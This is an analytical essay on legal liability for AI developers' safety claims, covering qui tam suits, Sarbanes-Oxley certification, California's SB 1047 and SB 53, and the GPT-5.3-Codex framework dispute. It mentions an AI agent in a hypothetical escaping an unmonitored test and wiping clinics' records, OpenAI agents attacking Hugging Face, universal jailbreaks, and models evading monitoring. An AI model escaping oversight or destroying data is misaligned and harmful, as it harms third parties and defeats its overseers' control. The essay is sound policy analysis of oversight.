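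Insiders filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam cases produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The person who sued typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

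These figures somewhat overstate what the government has recovered. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that they include large judgments still on appeal, among them the one against Janssen, from which the government had not yet collected anything. The Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* reports that 43% of qui tam recoveries, about $2.3 billion, came from cases the government had not joined, but the Janssen judgment probably accounts for most of that amount. Health care produced more than $5.7 billion of the overall total, so the record provides little evidence of how well the Act works for software.

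Still, qui tam suits address the difficulty of detecting false statements from outside a company, which the other kinds of false-statement liability mostly do not. Larkmoor's customers cannot see its overnight logs, but its engineers can, and the Act gives the engineers a reason to come forward and lets them sue.

The qui tam system might not survive in its present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that it violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, because private people who sue for the government exercise the power of federal officers without being appointed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court found these people are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing" position. Four other federal appeals courts had already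 rejected the challenge.

The Eleventh Circuit sent two further arguments against the qui tam provisions back to the trial judge, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). They rest on the clauses that give executive power to the president and require the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. At least three Supreme Court justices have also voiced doubts, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*. If the challengers eventually win, the government could still sue under the Act, but it would lose the people who bring it most of its cases. An AI law that relies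 on qui tam suits should therefore probably include a second way for insiders to report.

### Security promises without a breach

The closest precedents for AI safety are cybersecurity settlements. Security promises and safety claims both concern harm that may never occur, and buyers can rarely check them.

Illumina sells DNA-reading machines to customers that include federal agencies. The Justice Department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 the company sold machines whose software had known vulnerabilities, while falsely representing that the software met recognised security standards. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million without admitting liability. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine, and it maintained that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. A former Illumina director, who had brought the suit, received $1.9 million.

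The Defense Department requires many of its suppliers to score themselves against a list of 110 security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142, but it did not change the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025. The initial score might have been an honest mistake, but after the consultant's report the company could hardly claim that it didn't know the score was wrong.

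Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the false statements were material. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, came closer to a verdict. Its former head of cybersecurity alleged that it had won contracts by misrepresenting how well it met security rules. Aerojet argued that the government knew many contractors did not meet the rules and bought from them anyway. The judge thought a jury should decide, and Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, soon after the trial began.

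These sums are small for companies of Illumina's or Aerojet's size. But the government obtained them without waiting for an injury, which a tort plaintiff could not have done. It could also compare the companies' conduct with a detailed standard. Frontier AI has no accepted list of 110 controls, so a department that wants an equivalent certification would have to write a list into its contract.

### Larkmoor sells to the government

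Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs agrees on 1 March to pay Larkmoor $3 million a month for a model that summarises patients' records. The contract requires a signed statement that a person or an automated alarm monitors every test of the model. Larkmoor's head of safety signs it after reading logs that show a third of the tests run unmonitored. Larkmoor sends four invoices totalling $12 million by the end of June, and the department pays them.

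Falsity is easy to establish. Even if the invoices list only "model access, April", the false certification helped to win the contract, and courts have long treated invoices under a contract obtained by fraud as false claims. If there had been no certificate and the invoices had instead listed "access to a fully monitored model", the government could rely on implied certification.

Knowledge is easy to prove too, because the head of safety had read the logs. It would be harder to prove if the contract said only that Larkmoor "monitors" its tests. She might say she thought automatic logging counted as monitoring, even if nobody looked at the logs until morning. If she believed that, she made an honest mistake. But if she had written to a colleague, "Let's hope they never ask about the nights", Larkmoor could not rely on the ambiguity to show that she lacked knowledge.

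The main dispute would be over materiality. Larkmoor would argue that the department, like a chatbot user, had no reason to care about the tests. A government buyer can address that argument in the contract. The department could explain there, for instance, that an agent that escaped from a test might reach its own systems, and provide for suspending payment until monitoring resumed. It would also have to act on those terms. If it learned in May that the tests were unwatched and kept paying in full, Larkmoor would have very strong evidence that the certification was not material.

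That could be a serious weakness for AI contracts. A department whose staff depend on a model may be unable to stop paying for it at short notice, even if it is alarmed. The more useful the model is, the more likely the department is to keep paying, which will suggest that safety was immaterial. A contract that let the department withhold a tenth of each payment would give it a more realistic way to object.

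The damages are also uncertain. If a court found that an unmonitored model was worthless to the department, Larkmoor would owe three times $12 million, or $36 million. But the summaries were presumably useful, and if the court found that the department would have paid 5% less had it known the truth, the loss would be $600,000 and the tripled damages $1.8 million. Penalties on four invoices would add only about $57,000 to $114,000, because Larkmoor bills monthly, while a drug company's customers bill thousands of times a day.

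In the cheaper case, an engineer who sued would receive roughly $300,000 to $600,000, possibly after years of litigation. Some engineers at frontier developers earn more than that in a year, and they may also hold shares that would lose value if the lawsuit went badly for the company. A reward that persuades a hospital billing clerk to sue may therefore be too small to persuade them.

The Act also would not compensate the dental clinics whose records the agent wiped on 1 July. It covers only the government's losses, so the clinics would still have to sue in tort.

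### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

The False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved, but two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require executives at all public companies to sign certifications. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known about the false accounts.

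| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief executive and chief financial officer | The same two people |
| What they attest | They have reviewed the report; to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances; they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects |
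| State of mind | The main assurances about accuracy depend on what the signer knew | Knowing that the report does not comply; heavier penalties if the false certification was also wilful |
| Maximum penalty | Civil penalties, and a ban on serving as an officer or director of a listed company | $1 million and 10 years in prison; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

The chief executive of a company with forty subsidiaries cannot personally check all their accounts. Many chief executives therefore ask the head of each division to sign a similar statement, and the division heads ask the same of the people below them. This chain of internal sub-certifications ends with the people who keep the books.

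With a chain of signed certifications, a regional manager who would have ignored a doubtful entry may ask about it because her own name is on the form, and investigators can later see who vouched for what. But the chain also gives the chief executive assurances to produce in court. If forty managers signed, it is harder to prove that the chief executive knew the assurances were wrong.

At Larkmoor, the engineer who runs the overnight tests might sign a certification for the head of safety, who would sign one for the chief executive. If the engineer reports the gap on his form, the chief executive can't plausibly claim to have missed it. But if he is afraid to report it and signs anyway, he has given her a defence and may have put himself at legal risk.

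### Scrushy's acquittal and the accounting studies

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for a false Sarbanes-Oxley certification. He had founded HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him, and prosecutors had secret recordings of his conversations. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining charges.

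Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which nobody doubted, but not what he knew. One jury's verdict is weak evidence about certification in general, and these jurors may have distrusted witnesses who hoped for shorter sentences. Certification was also more useful against people below him. Weston Smith, one of the former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and went to prison. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil case, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered Scrushy to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

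Researchers have also examined whether investors value the signatures. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. Companies certified on different dates and a few missed the deadline, so researchers could compare how the market reacted. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant market reaction to companies that certified or to those that failed to. Investors may already have known whose accounts to distrust, or they may have thought a signature added nothing.

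*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2006) reports a different result for banks. Shares in the 42 bank holding companies subject to the order made unusual gains when the companies certified. A bank's loans are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from an executive's oath about a bank than from one about a supermarket. The sample is small, and all the companies certified within a few weeks of one another in a turbulent market. But if the explanation is right, it is encouraging for certification in AI, since a frontier developer's tests are at least as hard to inspect as a bank's loans.

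There is better evidence that the Act changed the accounts themselves. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) compared companies' reports before and after the certification requirements and found that companies became more cautious. They used less discretion to raise reported profits and recognised losses more quickly than gains.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) tracks how American listed companies shifted between two ways of inflating profit from 1987 onwards. A manager can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. He can also change the business itself, by cutting research or offering steep discounts in December to bring forward January's sales. Cohen, Dey and Lys estimated the first kind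 by measuring how far accounting adjustments departed from what a company's circumstances would predict, and the second by looking for unusual levels of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending.

Manipulation through accounting estimates rose steadily until 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation through business decisions was declining before the Act and rose significantly after it. Companies that only just met an important earnings target, and so had the most reason to manipulate, showed the same shift. Changing the business can harm a company more than adjusting its books, because a company that cuts research, for example, loses that research. It is also much harder to penalise, since the resulting accounts are accurate.

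None of these before-and-after comparisons can isolate the effect of the signature. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and required audits of internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had caused widespread alarm. The shift may still plausibly be a response to liability for false accounts, and AI developers could respond in a similar way. If Larkmoor had to certify that it monitored every "test", it might run its riskiest overnight work under another name or skip some tests, which would keep its certificate true but might make its models less safe.

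### California's perjury clause

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would have required frontier developers to certify their compliance. The June 2024 version, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), required a yearly certification under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also required developers to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model.

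The yearly document had to state facts about how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed and the testing that supported the certification. It also had to make predictions, on which experts disagree, about what "critical harms" (such as mass casualties from a biological weapon) the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail to prevent them.

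Critics focused on the predictions. Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", in a letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argues more carefully that a team of developers can't be expected to swear to what harms a model might cause when leading researchers are unsure.

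Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury is an intentional lie, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance would not qualify. He was right and Y Combinator's claim was wrong, because under California law a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false. An officer who honestly judged a risk to be small would not be a perjurer if disaster followed.

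Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, accepted most of that legal point but raised a practical one. It argued that officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. Their lawyers would tell them to add "a litany of risks", which would make the document less informative. The firm said this had happened under other disclosure rules, and cited a study in which analysts made worse decisions once companies' disclosures passed a certain volume. That study was about the amount of disclosure, not perjury, so it supports only part of the argument. The prediction is still plausible, because an officer can't easily be caught lying by listing too many risks.

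In August 2024, SB 1047's supporters accepted amendments to the bill's certifications. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certifications became "statements of compliance", covered by existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, and that the bill would create no new criminal liability. The amendments also let the attorney general seek civil penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations in their reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

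Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) suggests that dropping perjury might not have made much difference. Prosecutors rarely charge it and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is so hard to prove, and the threat serves mostly to emphasise that the truth matters. That may understate the effect on the people signing. The industry objected strongly to a penalty that it would almost never have faced, which suggests that executives worry about prison even when the odds are tiny. (It may also suggest that jail made a good slogan.)

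Both sides mostly ignored the requirement to describe how the officer had verified compliance, though it was probably the most useful part of the certificate. An officer could meet it without predicting anything, and an investigator could later check the description against emails, calendars and test logs.

### When a signature is worth requiring

Signing a vague sentence under penalty of perjury does not make it testable. A signature also doesn't help much with a forecast, because it can expose only a signer who did not believe what she wrote.

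A signed certification helps most when the law or the buyer requires the company to state a fact it would rather not mention. Larkmoor could leave overnight monitoring off its website, but if it were asked on a form what share of its tests had run unwatched in the last quarter, it would have to give the true figure, lie, or visibly refuse to answer. An engineer who saw a false figure would also know exactly which statement to report.

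A signature can also make it harder to claim ignorance if the signer has to state what she checked. Suppose the chief executive relied in good faith on the faulty dashboard. If the form required her to list her evidence, she would have to write "one dashboard", and she might then have someone check the logs. If an engineer had already warned her about the dashboard, that entry would help show that she had chosen not to investigate.

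## Predicting how developers word their claims when falsehood is punished

A signed form can require Larkmoor to state how many of its tests ran unwatched, but its staff choose the wording of most of what it publishes about safety. If the law penalises false statements, they can check each claim before publishing it, which is the response lawmakers want. They can also reword a claim so that nobody can prove it false, which usually costs less.

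### How developers can respond

Silence is the simplest response. Investors generally can't sue over a pure omission, so Larkmoor is safer if it never mentions monitoring. SB 53 restricts this option by making large frontier developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. But it does not require a chief executive to discuss catastrophic risk on a podcast, and its ban on materially false or misleading statements about that risk seems to cover podcasts too. An executive who might have speculated frankly about how a model could go wrong has one more reason to change the subject. (She probably had several already.)

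A developer can also say little about a particular release. Gallagher describes a case from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety policies. Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe. The answer gave outsiders no results to check.

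If a developer has to say something, it can use general language, which courts may dismiss as puffery. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and EU rules, states that the company "implements appropriate safety mitigations". An enforcer would first have to establish which mitigations were appropriate. The FTC can likewise treat a broken privacy promise as deception, but a website that says it "may share information with trusted partners" has promised almost nothing it could break.

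Opinions are also hard to prove false, even within the limits that *Omnicare* sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a new coding model, acknowledges that people may find new ways round the model's safeguards and then adds, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". This wording isn't necessarily evasive, because nobody could honestly state as a fact that such a risk is small enough. The company also gives its reasons, including that it monitors users and can ban them, and an opinion given with reasons can tell readers more than a bare assertion.

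Securities law protects a forecast better if it comes with meaningful warnings, which encourages companies to list many hypothetical risks. These lists can describe a known problem as only a possibility. In the same system card, OpenAI warns that undiscovered "universal jailbreaks", meaning techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, "may still exist". Testers hired to attack one of those safeguards had already found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute had built another in about ten. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed deleting the word "may". OpenAI published the test results in the same document, so a careful reader could reach that conclusion alone. If it had published only the warning, readers could not have judged from it how likely the problem was.

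A penalty for breaking a published plan also tempts developers to promise less. Gallagher describes how xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to coding models. No law penalised this at the time. But after SB 53 took effect, a lawyer who knew of this case would probably advise the next developer to leave the number out, because it allowed outsiders to notice the discrepancy.

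A developer can also avoid breaking its plan by rewriting it shortly beforehand. Pao and colleagues explain that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days. On Monday, Larkmoor could therefore withdraw its promise to watch every test, then leave a test unwatched on Tuesday and publish the change two weeks later. Having to justify the change in public might embarrass it, but a vague reason such as "our approach has evolved" would be enough.

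The FTC's rule that companies need a reasonable basis for objective claims directly rewards checking, as does any rule that depends on scienter, since an executive who has checked can show good faith. Pao and colleagues advise clients to document the factual basis of each AI claim before making it, and to send all such statements through one review. At Larkmoor, somebody following that advice would have opened the overnight logs in February. But Pao and colleagues also prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, and a client that adopts only that advice can avoid checking.

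Suppose it would cost Larkmoor $2 million a year to watch its overnight tests, and almost nothing to delete the sentence saying that it watches every test. If hospitals would bring in $5 million in profit, but only with that sentence in place, Larkmoor's best choice is to check, fix the gap and publish. If no customer asks for the claim, deleting it is $2 million cheaper. Doubling the fine for false statements would not change that comparison, because Larkmoor avoids the fine either way. A heavier penalty discourages lying, but it doesn't affect the choice between an honest specific claim and a vague one unless somebody wants the specific claim.

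### What companies do after investors sue them

The best evidence on how liability affects wording comes from company earnings forecasts. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined companies involved in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After a suit, companies told investors less. They were less likely to hold a conference call about earnings or to issue a forecast. The forecasts they did issue looked less far ahead, were less likely to contain numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did.

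Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Earnings surprises grew after the suits, and share prices moved more when results came out. The researchers also checked whether the companies had become worse at predicting their earnings, and found that their forecasts were about as accurate as before the period covered by the suit. Changes of chief executive and general trends in disclosure did not explain the results either. The companies apparently could have told investors as much as before but chose not to, even though Congress had given forecasts extra protection in 1995.

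This is close to what we would expect Larkmoor to do after a lawsuit over "We monitor every test". It might next write "We monitor our tests", and then stop writing about tests. But a company that has just been sued differs from others in many ways. It may have had a terrible year and have little good news for investors. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepts that disclosure fell in both amount and precision, but questions what this shows about managers' beliefs.

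Tone may matter as well as precision. The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) describes a later paper by Rogers, Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman, which found that companies facing securities suits had generally used more optimistic language than companies that were not. The researchers suggested that managing tone could be a straightforward way to reduce the risk of a suit. A company could follow that advice by changing only its wording. The correlation might also arise because managers who are hiding trouble both write more optimistically and get sued more often.

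Companies also adapt to what plaintiffs have to prove. In 2005 the Supreme Court required investors to show that a misstatement had caused their loss, which is harder when several pieces of news come out on the same day. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, studied more than 1,600 American listed companies that corrected their past accounts between 2003 and 2009. They found evidence that some managers bundled the bad news with other announcements to limit the risk of a suit, some of them in response to the 2005 decision. Larkmoor could do the same by disclosing its unwatched tests on the morning it launches a new model. The disclosure would be true and specific, but investors would still find it difficult to show what moved the share price.

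### When the threat of a suit brings news out

Investors can sue over late bad news as well as false good news. A manager who keeps quiet about expected poor results risks a sharper fall in the share price later, and more angry investors who bought in the meantime. The accounting researcher Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that managers therefore have a reason to release bad news early. If he was right, weakening the threat of a suit should make companies say less.

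A 1999 court ruling allowed researchers to test this. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, made securities suits harder to bring by requiring investors to set out facts that strongly suggested deliberate recklessness, whereas ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) reports a study by Joel Houston and three colleagues, who matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones outside them and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after.

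After the ruling, class actions fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in the other circuits. Companies in the Ninth Circuit had been about as likely as others to issue at least one earnings forecast a year, but they became about 6% less likely to do so. Three years later they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. In 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard that removed the difference, and forecasts in the Ninth Circuit became more common again. Houston and his colleagues also found fewer forecasts from Nevada companies after a 2001 state law lowered their risk of being sued. Another team found the same pattern in companies whose shares traded largely abroad, after a 2010 Supreme Court decision stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts.

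This is stronger evidence about cause than the study of sued companies, because the ruling came from outside the companies and was later undone. But not every study of this kind agrees. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* examines state laws that made it harder to file derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own managers. Companies in those states then disclosed more, issuing more earnings forecasts and voluntary announcements and writing longer discussions of their results. The effect came from companies that had faced a relatively high risk of derivative suits and had relatively uncertain businesses.

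The findings may be compatible, because a company that fears a suit for hiding bad news has a reason to issue forecasts, while one that has just been sued over its disclosures has a reason to stop issuing them. Derivative suits and class actions also punish somewhat different things, so managers may respond to them differently. Drawing a general law about liability and openness from these studies would be rash, and applying their percentages to AI would be even more so.

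Earnings differ from AI safety in a way that seems important, because a company must publish its results every quarter, so a manager who hides a bad quarter gains a few weeks at most. Larkmoor has no deadline for revealing that a third of its tests run unwatched. If no agent ever escapes, investors may never find out, and Larkmoor has little reason to warn them. Its position changes after 1 July, because the clinics will notice within hours that their records have gone. So developers will probably be fairly quick to announce accidents that are about to become public anyway, and much slower to announce weaknesses that have not yet caused an accident.

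### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Roughly, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so it applied the label as a precaution.

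Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law. The group said the High label triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, which here means the model deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

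OpenAI had anticipated the objection and wrote in its system card, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions. It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report such risks would require.

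The framework's entry for High cyber capability uses the phrase "in conjunction with" when explaining the danger that a model which also had long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. But the entry's list of what OpenAI must do requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the combination with autonomy is the only reason given in the entry for guarding against a misaligned model. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also supports it slightly, because it calls for a misalignment report when a model has High capability in some other area. But a company that meant to make autonomy a condition would normally have listed it as a requirement, so the Midas Project's reading seems more natural.

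Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The system card offers some support, since the model solved none of the challenges in multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. But the card also reports that the model passed 80% of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, up from about 53% for its predecessor, and describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

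OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. But when it could not reliably measure autonomy, it relied on substitute tests and assumed the model lacked that ability. Mowshowitz thought this inconsistency defeated OpenAI's defence, because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability should treat the model as having it. He also considered the original wording unambiguous, as did Steven Adler, who investigated the matter separately.

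Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had the same reaction. He said on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

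Internal emails could help settle what the words meant. If OpenAI's staff had discussed in April 2025 how autonomy would work as a condition, the later note was a clarification, but if nobody had mentioned the condition until GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, the note looks more like an excuse. Outsiders have no access to those emails, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

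Mowshowitz thought the law had at least made the breach easy to explain, but he was less happy with its incentives. SB 53 exposes OpenAI to a penalty for making a good commitment and being open about not meeting it, while a developer with a weaker framework would have had nothing to break. He also thought that fines in the low millions would not persuade a company to delay a release by even a day. For someone drafting a rule, the penalty on good commitments and openness is the more troubling problem, because a larger fine would make it worse.

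No public penalty appears to have followed. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The argument over the framework's wording resumed in July, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Calvin and the Midas Project's founder arguing that the models involved had reached "Critical", the level above High. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

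On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

The California Attorney General did sue in November, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's accusation, but the state uses the allegation to argue that the company's assurances to the public were misleading. The complaint concerns the July attack and later incidents, so the case may never resolve what "in conjunction with" meant.

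### Safety frameworks after they became enforceable

Before January 2026, a developer that broke its framework mostly risked bad publicity; since then, it has also risked a fine in California. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy and added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under California law. The new document takes several capability definitions nearly word for word from the Preparedness Framework, so readers can compare what OpenAI promises in each about the same kind of model.

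| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
| A model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Safeguards against misuse for external release, and against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations, tailored to the model and its deployment |
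| A model that can attack hardened targets with novel strategies, given only a broad goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce it |
| Manipulation of people | Outside its scope | Covered, with an approach still "exploratory" |
| Loss of human control | Partly covered, mainly through research categories and misalignment safeguards | A category of its own, with three tiers, mostly exploratory |

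On cybersecurity, the document that the law enforces is clearly weaker. A prosecutor could fairly easily check whether OpenAI had halted development, but would find it much harder to prove that the mitigations were not "appropriate", or that the remaining risk was above an "acceptable" level that OpenAI itself assesses. On manipulation and loss of control, though, the newer document covers more, probably at least partly because it also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice.

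It isn't clear whether the second framework was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If it was, OpenAI could argue that the disputed sentence was never legally binding, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

Anthropic made a similar change, according to Gallagher. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law's purposes. Gallagher calls this framework significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's group campaigns for stricter rules, and "thinner" is partly a judgement, but the two-document structure matches OpenAI's.

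System cards do not show that developers are all disclosing less. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz compared the documentation and found that OpenAI's system card had 33 pages and Anthropic's had 212, plus about 50 more on the risk of sabotage. Page counts are a crude measure, and OpenAI's model had a narrower purpose, but Anthropic published several times as much while both companies faced the same California law.

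### Liability or competition

The separate compliance documents are the best evidence that liability changed what developers wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second, less demanding document that was legally enforceable, while keeping a more detailed one of their own. If they had only wanted to keep up with competitors, they could have just weakened their existing policies. The comparison within OpenAI is especially useful because the same company was describing the same capabilities, and it promised less where a broken promise could lead to a fine.

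Some of this has more innocent explanations. A document that has to satisfy several legal systems tends towards general wording because each system uses different definitions. Lawyers also reasonably prefer not to turn an experimental policy into a legal duty when the science may change within months.

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is harder to attribute to liability. By then the company had given California a different document, and SB 53 required it to follow that document, not the commitment. Its staff cited measurement and competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral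 commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Vague wording also predates the law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 review on ailabwatch, calls the new version better than the old one but still "underspecified" and not much of a commitment on safeguards. OpenAI was also already planning for competition, since under that version it must take account of rival developers' releases when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. xAI ignored its limit on lying four months before SB 53 took effect. A fine that did not yet exist cannot explain those choices, though a company might have been anticipating the bills then before legislatures.

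Researchers cannot easily separate the causes as Houston's team did, because the law took effect for all the largest developers at the same time, leaving no similar group to compare them with. Comparing each company's binding promises with its voluntary ones is probably the best substitute. On that evidence, liability is a plausible explanation for why the binding documents are so general, but competition explains the weakening of the voluntary ones at least as well as liability does.

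The companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied became less specific after a lawsuit, but OpenAI's latest statement makes a specific claim. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* two days after California sued it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, in the statement, OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. A cautious lawyer would have struck out "all", because a single unmonitored use would prove the claim false. OpenAI knew of this risk, since it had admitted in August that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools. It may have decided that regulators and customers would no longer accept anything vaguer, and it may have checked the claim with unusual care.

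## Proving a harm, and predicting how developers respond when harm is punished

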